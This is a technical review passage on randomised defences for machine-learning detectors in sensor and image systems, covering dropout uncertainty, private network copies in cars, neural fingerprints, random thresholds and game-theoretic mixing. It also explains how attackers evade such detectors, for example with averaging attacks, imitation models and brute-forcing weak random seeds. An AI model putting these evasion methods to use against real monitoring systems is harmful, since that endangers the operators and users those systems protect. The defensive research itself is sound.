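Leaving out one device at a time works only if the attacker controls no more than one. If the wrist and ankle devices are both compromised, the detector would have to leave out both together, because readings from either one would still support the false activity.

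With three devices there are only three pairs to check, but the number of combinations grows quickly. An engine with 21 sensors has 1,330 possible groups of three and 20,349 groups of five. A detector that cannot check them all could predict from random subsets instead. If the attacker controls k of n sensors and the detector keeps s of them at random, the chance that it leaves out all the compromised ones is

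C(n − k, s)/C(n, s)

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s sensors from n. With 21 sensors, three of them compromised and ten kept, this is 12.4%. After 23 independent draws, there is a 95% chance that at least one subset was free of false readings. With five compromised sensors, the detector would need 131 draws.

The subsets have to be redrawn at random for each check. If an engineer drew 23 subsets once and used them for every check, on average about 63 of the 1,330 possible groups of three sensors would have at least one sensor in every subset. An attacker who learned the list and could choose which sensors to compromise would pick one of those groups, and no subset would ever be clean. With new subsets for each check, any group of three has only a 5% chance of having at least one sensor in every subset.

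Such a detector would also have to notice a single clean subset among many corrupted ones, so it needs a predictor that gives nearly the same answer from any ten genuine sensors. Most machines may not have enough overlapping sensors for this. Kurniawan, Ohsita and Murata propose a way to find where more sensors are needed. The designer lists the pairs of conditions that the system must distinguish, checks which pairs become confused when a likely group of sensors is missing, and adds sensors until the system can tell those conditions apart.

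## Choosing predictors or detectors at random

A system can also randomise the predictor or detector and leave the readings unchanged. Researchers have tested these defences mostly on image classifiers, so much of the evidence comes from photographs, road signs and handwritten digits.

### Disagreement within one network

The cheapest way to get many models out of one is dropout, which switches off a random selection of a network's internal units. Engineers normally use it only during training, so that the network does not rely too heavily on any one unit, and leave every unit on afterwards. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, kept dropout on after training. They ran each image through the network 50 times, with different units off each time, and measured how much the answers varied:

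U(x) = (1/T) Σ ‖yᵢ‖² − ‖(1/T) Σ yᵢ‖²

Here yᵢ is the list of class probabilities from pass i, T is the number of passes, and ‖y‖² is the sum of the squares of the entries in y. U is the total variance of the probabilities across passes, and is zero if every pass gives the same probabilities. Suppose an engine classifier gives "steady" a probability of 90% on half the passes and 30% on the other half, and "failing" is the only other class. U is then 0.70 − 0.52 = 0.18.

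Earlier work had shown that a network trained with dropout approximates a Bayesian model, in which the spread of the predictions measures uncertainty. Feinman and colleagues expected adversarial images to lie in regions where the network had seen little data and was therefore uncertain. For three of their five attacks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, more than 98% of the adversarial images had a higher uncertainty, U, than the originals.

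One of the other attacks kept altering the input well after the prediction had changed. With that attack, only 60.7% of the altered digits and 4.0% of the altered CIFAR-10 photographs had a higher U than the originals. The network gave the wrong answer with such high confidence that switching off units made little difference. A detector that used U alone would have rated nearly all of those altered photographs as safer than the originals.

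Feinman and colleagues therefore added a second measure, which estimates how close an image's internal representation is to those of training images in the predicted class. The combined score ranked a random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random genuine or noisy one 85.5% to 92.6% of the time, depending on the dataset.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested the dropout check along with nine other detectors. The check caught 75% of altered digits and 95% of altered photographs made by a strong attack that was not designed to evade it. Carlini and Wagner then treated "detected" as one more class that the attack had to avoid, and the check still caught 60%.

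That result made the defence look fairly good, but Carlini and Wagner traced it to a fault in their attack. The attack used the classifier's raw scores for one part of its goal and probabilities for the other, and the two varied on such different scales that no weighting could balance them. They changed the goal and report that suitable goals defeat all ten detectors. An attacker can make U small by finding an input that nearly every thinned network puts in the same wrong class, which is the aim of an averaging attack.

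Avoiding detection required larger changes to the simplest images, those in MNIST. For the closeness measure, the average size of the change rose from 2.05 to 3.81, enough that people could begin to notice it. On CIFAR-10, none of the ten detectors forced the attacker to make a visible change. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review, cites Carlini and Wagner's lesson that randomisation can increase the size of the change an attacker needs. That could be useful for sensor data if another check, such as a residual test, catches the larger change.

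Dropout detection on its own is now mainly of historical interest as a defence, although researchers have continued to use it. *Adversarial Artifact Detection in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2022) applies it to brain signals recorded from the scalp. The paper describes dropout uncertainty combined with the closeness measure as the most robust of ten defences against attackers with full access to the model. This combination could still fail, because the ranking only means that it is harder to defeat than the other nine.

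### Private copies of a camera's model

All the thinned networks in a dropout detector share one set of weights, so an attacker who obtains them can reproduce every network. Song, Yan and Tan (2019), in *Moving Target Defense for Embedded Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples*, give each device its own weights. They were concerned about driver-assistance cameras because a manufacturer usually installs the same network in every car. An attacker can buy one car, extract the network and design a road-sign sticker that works on all the others.

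The fork moving target defence (fMTD) method starts from the factory-supplied neural network. The car's computer adds random noise to every weight, in proportion to the range of weights in that layer, and then retrains the network until its accuracy stops improving. It repeats this with new noise to make more copies. Retraining from the factory's weights was up to four times faster than training from scratch. A small computing board of the kind used in vehicles made 20 copies for reading road signs in about 45 minutes, so an electric car could make a new set while charging overnight.

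When the camera captures a sign, every copy classifies it. If the copies disagree by more than a set amount, the system raises an alarm and asks the driver to identify the sign. Otherwise it uses the majority answer. The attacker in the study knew the factory's network, the training data and the method, but not the random numbers.

#### Results on road signs

Song and colleagues first measured how well adversarial examples built for one network transferred to a single new network with the same design. The new network misclassified 6.72% of the altered MNIST digits, 17.3% of the altered CIFAR-10 photographs and 7.17% of the altered road signs. One private network would therefore stop most of these attacks, but it would not detect any of them.

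In tests on a German dataset with 43 types of road sign, fMTD detected more than 90% of attacks when it used 20 copies and raised an alarm at any disagreement among them. With stronger noise in the weights, it detected all attacks as long as there were more than three copies.

The same sensitivity produces false alarms, because each extra copy is another chance for a disagreement over a genuine sign. At a false alarm rate of 4%, the system gave the right answer on more than 99% of genuine signs and nearly 100% of altered ones. Those figures assume that the driver always answers correctly. A driver who passed 200 signs on a journey would answer about eight unnecessary questions, which may be too many to guard against a rare attack. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, which were harder to classify, raising an alarm at any disagreement gave a false alarm rate above 20%.

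#### Stopping when the answer is clear

Running 20 networks on every sign takes time. Running them in parallel helped little because they shared a graphics processor, so Song and colleagues ran them one after another and stopped early when they could. The system starts with three networks picked at random. If they agree closely enough, it accepts their answer. Otherwise, it adds one network at a time until they agree closely enough or it has used all 20.

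When the rule required complete agreement, three copies were enough for 68% of inputs, and the system used 8.37 on average. It took about half as long as running all 20 in parallel. When the rule accepted a bare majority, the system used 3.08 copies on average and took about a fifth of the time. At a false alarm rate of 4%, early stopping lowered the share of attacks that the system handled correctly by 2.2%.

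That loss could be larger against a better attack. Suppose a sticker makes ten of the 20 copies give the same wrong answer. Running all 20 would always expose the disagreement. If the system draws three copies, the chance that all three are among the ten is

C(10, 3)/C(20, 3) = 120/1,140 ≈ 10.5%

The device chooses again at random from its copies each time the camera classifies a sign, so a sticker on the sign would probably evade detection at least once in seven attempts. Here the random choice saves time but weakens detection, so a device that can run all its copies in time should do so.

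### Why the copies' errors do not multiply

Transfer rates can be multiplied only if the networks' errors are independent. If they were, an altered road sign that fools one new network 7.17% of the time would fool all three of a set of three with probability 0.0717³, or about one in 2,700, and all 20 of a set of 20 with a probability of around 10⁻²³.

Song and colleagues' measurements show that the errors are not independent. They trained 20 new networks separately and tested them all on the same adversarial examples. If errors were independent at the measured transfer rates, at least one network would have been wrong on 75 to 98% of the examples, depending on the dataset, but the networks disagreed on only 51%. They were unanimous on the other 49%, and unanimously wrong in 0.5% of those cases, or about one example in 400. This figure rests on only a few images, but with independent errors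 even one such case would have been almost impossible, even at the highest transfer rate.

Training the networks separately did not make their errors independent, because they had the same design and learned from the same data. For two networks that each err with probability p, the chance that both err is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. With p = 7.17% and ρ = 0, this is 0.5%. With ρ = 0.3 it is 2.5%, five times as high.

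The effect grows with the number of copies. Suppose 5% of altered signs fool every possible copy, and the rest fool each copy independently 2.3% of the time. The average transfer rate is still about 7.2%, but adding copies cannot bring the share of undetected attacks below 5%.

The attacker can also increase the correlation. All the attacks on fMTD in the study used only the factory's network. An attacker with the training data could make 20 copies by the same procedure with different random numbers, then search for a sticker that fools as many of them as possible. This attack averages over the random numbers used to make the copies, and the sticker would probably fool far more of the car's private copies. A larger change also helps, since attacks transferred to a new network more often as the size of the change increased in Song and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10.

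Song and colleagues recognise that the attacker starts with a lot of information, and call their copies a "quasi-secret". Their detection rates are therefore good evidence of how well the defence works against an attacker who has done no more than steal the factory's network. The transfer rates of 7 to 17% are probably too low for an attacker who also makes copies.

### Drawing a detector for each input

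Another option is to keep one predictor and choose the detector at random, as Fisher and colleagues propose. Making thousands of full detectors would take a lot of computation, so they build very small ones, called neural fingerprints, from the predictor's internal activity.

A fingerprint is the average output of 50 randomly chosen neurons in the last layers of the network. Fisher and colleagues reasoned that an attack mainly changes the neurons that decide the classification, while many others still carry traces of the true class. For each class, they collected 400 genuine images and 400 images from other classes that an attack had pushed into it. They then drew sets of 50 neurons at random and measured how well each set's average separated the two groups:

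d = (difference between the two averages)/(standard deviation within a group)

This is Cohen's d, a standard measure of effect size. If d exceeds a chosen value, the set joins the bank of fingerprints for that class.

To check a new image, the detector takes fingerprints from the bank for the predicted class. It calculates how likely their values would be for a genuine image and for an attacked one, using a bell curve fitted to each group. It then multiplies the likelihoods across fingerprints for each group and compares the two products.

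With d = 1 and a false alarm rate of 1%, one fingerprint would catch only about 9% of attacks. Twenty independent fingerprints of the same strength would together catch 98%, but only 62% if each pair had a correlation of just 0.1. The fingerprints in a bank share few neurons, but they can still be correlated because different neurons can respond to the same features of an image.

#### Results against standard attacks

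Fisher and colleagues tested fingerprints on ImageNet photographs, with two networks of different designs. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the detector caught between 96.5% and 98.7% of attacks, and at 5% it caught at least 99.4%. A version fitted only to genuine images, which is useful for an operator who cannot predict what attacks will look like, caught between 93.6% and 97.4% at the 1% rate.

The experiments appear to have used the best 20 of 100,000 fingerprints for each class, rather than a new random draw for each image. A detector that drew from a large bank would have to use weaker fingerprints, so it would probably catch fewer attacks. The published rates show that good fingerprints exist, but they don't measure the protection gained by choosing among them in secret.

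Both attacks in the tests were standard gradient methods that stopped once the network was at least 70% confident in the wrong class. Neither was designed to avoid the fingerprints.

#### Could one input satisfy most of the family?

If the last layers contain 2,000 neurons, there are about 10¹⁰⁰ ways to choose 50 of them for a fingerprint. However, every fingerprint averages outputs from the same 2,000 neurons. An attacker who made all 2,000 outputs match those for a genuine image of the wrong class would pass every possible fingerprint.

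This resembles the logit matching that defeated the noise test of Roth and colleagues. The match need not be perfect, because genuine images also vary. Whether a small enough change can achieve this for fingerprints is an open question, but a photograph has far more pixel values than the network has neurons in its last layers, so the attacker has plenty of freedom in choosing the change.

Attackers might have less freedom with sensor data. The engine window described earlier has 1,050 sensor readings, fewer than the 2,000 neurons in this example, so an attacker might not be able to match every neuron closely. But neurons that respond alike are easier to match together. A designer could test this by attacking one half of the bank and then checking the altered windows with the other half. If the windows passed both halves equally often, keeping the draw secret would add almost no protection.

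### Random limits on signal strength

A detector with a random threshold can have the same weakness in a much simpler form. In the doctoral dissertation *Machine Learning-Based Intrusion Detection Under Adversarial Influence* (York University, Toronto), Madani (2021) studied wireless sensors and other small connected devices. Each device's messages carry an identifying address, which an attacker can copy to send false readings in the device's name. The receiver can check the sender's identity by measuring signal strength, which depends on the sender's power and position.

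An attacker can defeat a fixed check by adjusting the transmitter's power. The attacker in the study knew the genuine device's model and normal power but not its location. It listened from four places to estimate where the sender and receiver were, then calculated roughly how much power it needed. It then sent trial messages at different powers. The receiver acknowledged every message it accepted, so the attacker knew when a trial had worked. After each round, the attacker used a statistical model to choose the power it was still most uncertain about.

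Madani's defence uses ten ranges of acceptable signal strength, one inside another, all centred on the genuine device's average. The receiver picks one at random when it checks a message. Narrow ranges reject more false messages but also more genuine ones. The settings in the experiment favoured the wider ranges, but the false alarm rate was still about 10%.

In a simulated office, an attacker could find a power that gave almost exactly the success rate it wanted against the fixed check. Against the random ranges, it needed more trial messages to reach a high success rate, and its actual success rate fell further below its target as the target rose. Its results also varied much more between attempts.

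The random choice therefore slowed the attacker's search, but some signals could still pass every range. Because the ranges are nested, a signal in the narrowest of the ten passes whichever one the receiver picks. An attacker who matched the genuine device's average strength and natural variation would get through as often as the device itself, about nine times in ten. If the ranges only partly overlapped, no single value would pass them all, but the receiver would also reject more genuine messages.

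The false alarms also make an attacker's trials harder to notice. If the 10% rate applies to each message, a sensor that transmits once a second causes about 360 false alarms an hour, and an operator would probably not notice another hundred alarms caused by the trials.

Madani also showed that randomness can delay an attacker only to a limited extent. In one small example, a system picked one of three cut-offs (3, 4 or 5) at random and accepted any value at or above it. A search method designed for fixed cut-offs used 34 queries and misjudged the boundary by about 0.6. Madani's method, which allows for the randomness, used 122 queries and was almost exact. In a similar example with two features, the methods used 57 and 254 queries, and Madani's was again more accurate. To allow for the randomness, the attacker needed roughly four times as many queries, which matters only if each query is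 slow or risks exposure.

The dissertation describes a trade-off that applies to any pool of classifiers. If the classifiers are all accurate, they mostly agree, so an attacker who evades one will often evade the rest. Less accurate classifiers may disagree more and so confuse the attacker, but the system then makes more mistakes on genuine data.

### How each kind of secret leaks

Some of these defences keep a small pool of known models and hide only which one is in use. Others hide the weights, as fMTD does, or make a new random choice for every input, as Fisher and colleagues propose.

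| Secret | How to attack without learning it | How it leaks | How to renew it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which known model is in use | Find a change that fools the whole pool | Inputs on which the models disagree identify the current one | Pick again |
| Private weights | Train similar models and attack those | The system's answers help the attacker train a closer imitation, and access to the device exposes the weights | Retrain |
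| A new draw for each input | Find a change that passes most draws | Repeated attempts reveal how often an input passes | Each input renews it |

Hiding which model is in use gives the least protection. Song and colleagues criticise an earlier defence that picked one of a few known models for each input, because an attacker may be able to fool all of them. It also had no way to detect an attack, since only one model saw each input. If the same model stays in use for a while, an attacker can quickly identify it. For example, three well-chosen inputs can identify one model among eight if each input halves the remaining candidates.

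Private weights contain far more secret information, and they differ from one device to the next. But they stay the same until the next retraining, so the attacker has time to learn from the system's behaviour. Fisher and colleagues describe the usual method: send the model many inputs, train a substitute on its outputs and attack the substitute. A camera that shows its outputs only to the driver leaks much less this way than a wireless receiver that acknowledges every message it accepts. The attacker may also already have the factory's network, which is a good first approximation to all the copies.

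If the system makes a new random draw for each input, an attacker can learn an input's probability of success, which is often all they need. An attacker who has the full bank of fingerprints can estimate this probability offline, and one without a copy can estimate it from live attempts. For an input that passes half the time, an estimate from 100 attempts is typically within five percentage points of the true rate.

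Drawing from a private pool combines two of these secrets. The attacker could no longer measure pass rates offline on the exact models, and would have to rely on imitations or risk setting off alarms on the live system. A car could do this with fingerprints by making its own bank from a retrained copy of its network. That would help only if inputs built to pass an imitation bank often failed on the car's real one.

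## Setting the threshold, the mix of checks and the number of draws

Whichever part of a system the designer randomises, the detector usually compares a score with a threshold. The designer must choose the threshold and how many random draws go into the score. If there are several checks but only enough computing time for one, the designer must also choose how often to use each.

### Calibrating on clean data

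Calibration starts with readings the designer has good reason to believe are genuine. They should cover every condition the detector will run in, because a threshold that is right on average can be badly wrong in particular conditions. Suppose an engine spends 95% of its monitored time in cruise and 5% in take-off. A single threshold with an overall false alarm rate of 1% could flag 0.5% of cruise windows and 10.5% of take-off windows, and crews would soon ignore alarms during take-off. Setting a separate threshold for each phase avoids this, as long as an attacker cannot falsify the signal the detector uses to identify the phase.

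The software scores each clean window as it will in service, with the same number of draws, and makes new draws for every window. If an engineer reuses one set of draws, the threshold will fit that set and may be wrong for others.

To get a false alarm rate of about 1% from 1,000 clean windows, the engineer sorts the scores and sets the threshold at the tenth highest. The true rate would average 1% over many such calibrations, but in any one it could easily be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.6%. Using the fifth-highest score instead gives about 97% confidence that the rate is below 1%, though the detector will miss more attacks. Even with a threshold above every clean score, it takes about 3,000 clean windows to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.1%. These figures assume independent windows. Heavily overlapping windows, like those used to set ILID's thresholds, carry much less information.

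The engineer then runs the detector on clean data not used for calibration, preferably from other machines or months. Among 1,000 new windows, 4 to 17 alarms would be consistent with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Forty alarms would suggest that the calibration data did not include some normal condition. If the engineer changes the threshold, confirming the new one requires another unused set of data.

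Thresholds go out of date as sensors age and operators change how they use machines. A lasting rise in the alarm rate is the obvious sign, but a fall is also worth investigating because it could indicate an attack. The imitation attacks on Roth and colleagues' noise test set off fewer alarms than genuine images did.

Recalibrating automatically on recent readings is risky, since an attacker who makes small changes over several months could shift the threshold. Leaving out every window that the detector flagged also removes the highest genuine scores, which lowers the next threshold. After three such recalibrations, a 1% false alarm rate becomes about 4%. It is safer to recalibrate on readings that someone has confirmed independently, for example with a second instrument, and to keep the original clean data for comparison.

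### How many draws to use

A randomised score varies for two reasons. Genuine windows differ from one another, and the same window gets a different score with each draw. Averaging over more draws reduces only the second kind of variation. If the standard deviation is b between windows and w between draws, the average of n draws has a standard deviation of

√(b² + w²/n)

Suppose that b is 1, w is 2, genuine scores average zero, and an attack adds 4 to the score. If the scores follow a bell curve, a false alarm rate of 1% gives these results:

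| Draws per window | Threshold | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2 | 30% |
| 4 | 3.3 | 69% |
| 16 | 2.6 | 89% |
| 64 | 2.4 | 94% |
| Unlimited | 2.3 | 95% |

The first 16 draws provide nearly all the benefit. Calibration must use the same number of draws as the working detector, as the table also shows. If an engineer set the threshold with 16 draws and then ran the detector with one to save time, the false alarm rate would be 12%.

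More draws also make the average easier for an attacker to predict, but secrecy may become unnecessary if there are enough of them. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) describes a way to turn a random classifier into a fixed one. The designer makes the draws once, in advance, and the classifier always takes a majority vote over them. The number of draws needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of attacks available. For one genuine input, a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality) gives

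t ≥ ln(N/δ) / [2(½ − p)²]

Here t is the number of draws, N the number of possible attacks, p the largest share of draws that any one attack can fool, and δ the acceptable chance that some attack defeats the vote. With p = 30% and δ = 1%, the vote needs about 230 draws for a million possible attacks and about 400 for a trillion. If an attacker can set each of the 1,050 readings in an engine window to any of ten levels, the vote needs about 30,000 draws.

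This guarantee holds even if the attacker knows all the draws, and repeating an attack gains nothing. But it requires p to be below one half. If a single change fools 60% of draws, adding more draws to the vote makes that change more likely to succeed.

### How many alarms an operator will see

A detector that makes one decision a second makes 86,400 a day. At a false alarm rate of 1%, it raises 864 false alarms a day, which is too many to investigate.

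One remedy is to alert the operator only after three alarms in a row. If false alarms are independent, the expected number falls to

86,400 × 0.01³ ≈ 0.09 a day

or about one every 12 days. The rule also makes attacks harder to catch. If a single check catches 90% of attacks, the chance that three in a row all do so is 0.9³, or 73%. A longer attack gives the detector more chances, and over ten seconds the probability of three alarms in a row rises to 99.5%. The rule therefore weakens detection mainly against short attacks.

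Successive readings are rarely independent, so both figures are unreliable. A worn bearing that makes one genuine reading look odd will probably do the same to the next. If each false alarm has a 50% chance of being followed by another, the probability of three in a row is 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25%, and this happens 216 times a day instead of once every 12 days. Detection results can also be correlated. If the 90% means that the detector catches the same nine attacks in ten on every check, requiring three alarms in a row catches 90% of attacks rather than 73%, but the rest go undetected however long they last.

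New random draws remove only part of this correlation, because a new draw does not change an odd reading. With the standard deviations in the table above, two scores for the same window have a correlation of 0.2 if each uses one draw and 0.8 if each averages 16. An engineer should therefore estimate the rate of triple alarms by counting them on long, unbroken stretches of clean data, not by cubing the rate for single alarms.

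Most alarms will be false if attacks are rare. The share that are real is

aD / [aD + (1 − a)F]

where a is the share of windows under attack, D the detection rate and F the false alarm rate. Suppose attackers are active in one window in 100,000. With single checks (D = 90%, F = 1%), about one alarm in 1,100 is real. With three independent alarms in a row, 88% are real. But if false alarms come in runs, as in the example above, the figure is only about one in 340.

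### Choosing between two checks

Suppose a detector has time for only one of two checks on each reading. One check leaves out each sensor in turn, and the other adds noise. The attacker can make a large change to one sensor or small changes to all of them. The table gives invented detection rates.

| | Large change to one sensor | Small changes to all sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-out check | 90% | 10% |
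| Noise check | 30% | 70% |

If the defender always uses the leave-out check, the attacker makes small changes and gets caught 10% of the time. If the defender always uses the noise check, the attacker changes one sensor and gets caught 30% of the time. Now let the defender use the leave-out check with probability q. The detection rates become

large change: 0.9q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.6q

small changes: 0.1q + 0.7(1 − q) = 0.7 − 0.6q

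The attacker will choose the attack with the lower detection rate, so the defender does best by making the two rates equal. That happens at q = 1/3, where the detector catches either attack 50% of the time.

The attacker can do the same calculation. If a share p of attacks are large changes, the leave-out check catches 0.1 + 0.8p of all attacks and the noise check catches 0.7 − 0.4p. The two rates are equal at p = ½, again with a detection rate of 50%. When both sides use these mixes, neither can do better by changing only its own, so this is a Nash equilibrium.

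The best mix also depends on how much harm each attack does. If an undetected large change does three times as much harm as undetected small changes, the defender should equalise the expected harm:

3(0.7 − 0.6q) = 0.3 + 0.6q

This gives q = ¾. The attacker's best mix then uses the more harmful attack only a quarter of the time, because the defender checks for it more often.

The calculation covers only the listed attacks. If the attacker finds a third one that each check catches 35% of the time, no mix of the two checks can guarantee a detection rate above 35%. A computer with time for both checks should run both on every reading, with slightly higher thresholds to keep the combined false alarm rate down.

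### Random thresholds on what the attacker gains

Attackers can also choose the size of an attack, and false alarms harm defenders. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2016) solves a game that includes both. An attack v earns the attacker a reward R(v), minus a fixed amount c if the defender detects it. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains, plus a penalty for each false alarm on normal behaviour.

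They proved that the defender can do as well by choosing at random among thresholds on the attacker's reward, R(v), as by using any other kind of rule. With 20 possible attack patterns, there are about a million ways to decide which ones to flag, but only 21 are thresholds on the reward. Such a detector ranks readings by how much an attacker would gain from them, which may be very different from how unusual they look. For an engine monitor, that might mean ranking windows of readings by how far they raise the estimate of remaining life.

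Let r₁, r₂ and so on be the possible rewards, in increasing order. Except at the ends of the range in use, the probability of choosing the threshold at rᵢ is

(rᵢ − rᵢ₋₁)/c

An attacker has no reason to prefer a larger or smaller attack if the chance of detection rises with the attack's size just fast enough for the extra expected loss to cancel the extra gain. For example, if an attacker gains 10 for each degree added to a reading and loses 40 when caught, each extra degree must raise the chance of detection by 25 percentage points. The attacker's best response is to imitate only the normal behaviour that brings the highest rewards. As the loss from each false alarm grows, the defender sets higher thresholds and the attacker makes larger attacks.

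Dritsoula and colleagues also used the game to work out what an extra source of data is worth. In their example, a network operator who already counted visits to a valuable server also began to monitor failed connections. The operator gained a lot while the attacker was unaware of the new monitoring, but much less once the attacker knew and adapted. An engineer deciding whether to buy another sensor should therefore estimate its value against an attacker who knows about it.

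In the game, the attacker keeps the reward even when caught, the penalty for being caught is the same for every attack, and the two sides play only once. The first assumption could suit false meter readings that distort a grid's operation for several minutes before anyone responds, but not a monitor that blocks a reading before the predictor uses it. *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (2021) reaches the same kind of defence, a random choice among threshold rules. It finds that the best rules form a very simple family, with a VC dimension (a measure of flexibility) of 1, which should make them easier to learn from data.

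*Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues, 2016) describes how to learn the mix from examples, so the designer does not have to list every attack and its detection rate. The defender chooses a probability distribution over the classifier's weights, and the attacker chooses one over altered inputs. The defender's loss combines classification errors with a penalty on the weights, while the attacker's combines failed attacks with a penalty for changing the data. Training looks for a pair of distributions where neither side can lower its expected loss by changing only its own distribution.

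Such a pair does not always exist, but it is certain to if both expected costs are continuous and each side's cost is quasi-convex in its own choices, meaning that no two regions of low cost are separated by higher costs. Rota Bulò and colleagues report a better balance between detection and false alarms than earlier secure classifiers achieved on handwritten digits, spam and malicious PDF files, even against attacks that differed from those assumed in training.

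### Can a random classifier beat the best fixed one?

Mixing beat both fixed checks in the two-by-two game, but the defender had only those two to choose from. Studies appear to conflict on whether a random classifier can beat every possible fixed one.

Pinot and colleagues proved that a random mixture can outperform any fixed classifier. They started with the fixed classifier, found the best attack on it, and added a second classifier that is the best response to that attack. The mixture picks the original classifier more than half the time. They also proved that the game has no equilibrium if neither side randomises, because retraining against the best attack always makes a different attack best. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) shows that approximate equilibria always exist when both sides can randomise.

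Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, proved that with two classes, for any random classifier, some fixed classifier does at least as well. But randomising can help if the defender can use only certain classifiers, such as those with straight-line boundaries. In one of their examples, half the data lie at a single point in one class, and the rest are split evenly among three points in the other. The best straight-line classifier has an error rate of one third under attack. Choosing between two such lines by coin toss reduces it to a quarter.

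A designer could also combine the two lines into a fixed rule that assigns class 1 if either line does, or one that assigns it only if both lines do. The proof implies that the error rates of these two rules average exactly a quarter, so at least one of them is no worse than the coin toss. Neither rule has to be a straight line, which is why the coin toss could beat every classifier originally allowed.

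They also give a general formula for when a mix beats its own members:

error of the mix = average error of its members − average gap

The gap for an input is the share of the mix that an attacker can fool using a separate change for each member, minus the largest share that one change can fool. The mix beats its best member only if the average gap is larger than the difference between the average member's error and the best member's. This extends Dbouk and Shanbhag's condition for two classifiers to any number of classifiers. The most favourable case is when an attacker can fool every member separately but no two together, and a mix of infinitely many such members has an error rate of zero. If the boundaries are nested, like Madani's ranges of signal strength, the gap is zero and the mix cannot beat its best member.

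The two sets of results differ in whether they penalise the attacker. Pinot and colleagues apply a penalty, either for each input altered or for the size of the change, and their theorem counts it in the defender's favour, whereas Gnecco Heredia and colleagues apply none. A penalty seems reasonable for a detector that people act on, because the attacker risks setting off an alarm with every false reading. However, a mixture can then score better by increasing the attacker's penalty, without reducing the number of errors.

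With three or more classes, the best random classifier can be strictly better than every fixed one. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) identifies three conditions that the structure of the data must meet for randomness to help, and constructs cases where it greatly reduces the error rate. The two-class result applies to a detector that only decides whether to raise an alarm, but not to a predictor that labels an engine as steady, degrading or critical.

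An engineer may know that a good fixed classifier exists without knowing how to build it. Dbouk and Shanbhag constructed a case where averaging the scores of several models, the obvious approach, did worse under attack than any of the models alone. A random mix of models never does worse than its worst member, but training a good mix is also difficult. In one of Dbouk and Shanbhag's tests of Pinot and colleagues' method, replacing the averaging attack with a stronger one cut accuracy from 61.1% to 40.7%.

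All these comparisons use average error, which understates the risk from attackers who can retry against a randomised classifier. For a simple alarm, a designer should therefore try combining the checks into a fixed rule first, and randomise if the fixed rule takes too much computing time or if tests show that randomising works much better.

### Random numbers, computing time and responses

A random choice, such as the secret bits that switch a sensor's power, is easier to guess if the generator favours some outcomes. Entropy, measured in bits, describes how unpredictable the choice is, and a software generator's output cannot have more entropy than its seed. A 32-bit seed has about 4.3 billion possible values. An attacker who has observed some past draws, for example by recording radar pulses, could test all of these values in about 72 minutes at a million a second. A random 128-bit seed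 has too many possible values to search this way. Small devices need particular care at start-up, when they may not yet have gathered enough physical noise, and identical units could end up with the same seed.

If a manufacturer installed the same seed in every unit, anyone who bought one could extract the seed for all of them. Each device should instead generate its own seed and keep it in protected memory. Some defences need the same draws in two places, such as an actuator that adds a watermark and a control room that checks for it. Both can calculate the draws by applying a cryptographic function to a shared secret key and a message counter. The counter has to keep its value through a restart, or the sequence will repeat.

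A long-lived secret can support a limited guarantee. *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) describes a method that divides the space of inputs into random cells. If an attacker knows the code and the original classifier but not the random bits, the chance that a given change alters the label has an upper limit. This limit rises with the length of the change and the square root of the number of readings. It applies only to changes chosen without knowledge of the cells. An attacker could gradually learn the cells through queries, as with Anagram's mask, so the operator would need to redraw them regularly.

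Computing time limits the number of draws. If each draw takes 5 milliseconds and the controller needs an answer within 50, the detector can use ten, which would catch about 85% of attacks in the earlier example. A system that can wait longer could make four draws for every reading and another 64 for the 10% that look most suspicious, an average of 10.4 per reading. But some readings would then take 340 milliseconds, and an attack that looked harmless in the first four draws would not get the other 64. At one check a second, waiting for three alarms in a row also adds a delay of at least two seconds.

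The designer has to decide in advance what the system does after an alarm. Checking the reading again with new draws and accepting it if it passes removes many false alarms, but it also gives the attacker a second chance. The system can avoid this by combining the old and new draws into a single score, with a threshold calibrated for that procedure.

The right response also depends on how long the system can wait. An airline can withhold an estimate of engine life until someone inspects the engine, but a brake controller needs each wheel's speed immediately, so it might estimate a missing speed from the other wheels. The designer should test that fallback as thoroughly as the detector, because an attacker who can set off alarms can choose when the car relies on it.

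## Testing the detector against an attacker who knows it

Calibration on genuine readings sets the false alarm rate, but the miss rate depends on the attacker, so a designer can only estimate it by attacking the detector as hard as possible. This is easy to do badly because the randomness that hinders an attacker also hinders the tester. Most of the studies that show this used image classifiers. The particular models and scores in the studies from 2018 to 2023 are out of date, but evaluations from 2025 and 2026 still have the same problems. The steps below are in the order a tester would take them.

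### State what the attacker can see

Athalye and colleagues list what a designer might reveal or keep secret: the model's design and weights, the training method and data, the random values or only their distribution, and whether the attacker can send queries and see scores or just labels. For a detector, the list should also include the threshold and whether the attacker can tell when an alarm is raised. They also ask for claims that someone else can test. For an engine monitor, such a claim might be that it catches 90% of attacks that change no reading by more than 2% of its range, with a 1% false alarm rate, when the attacker has one attempt and knows everything except the random values in use at the time.

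Test results can change completely with the attacker's access to the system. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (Sharad, Truong and colleagues, 2020) defines three levels of access. A blackbox attacker has only public information, a greybox attacker knows part of the system, and a whitebox attacker knows all of it, including the defence. The paper's defence adds a random amount to every pixel and then simplifies the image, for example by using fewer colours or smoothing it.

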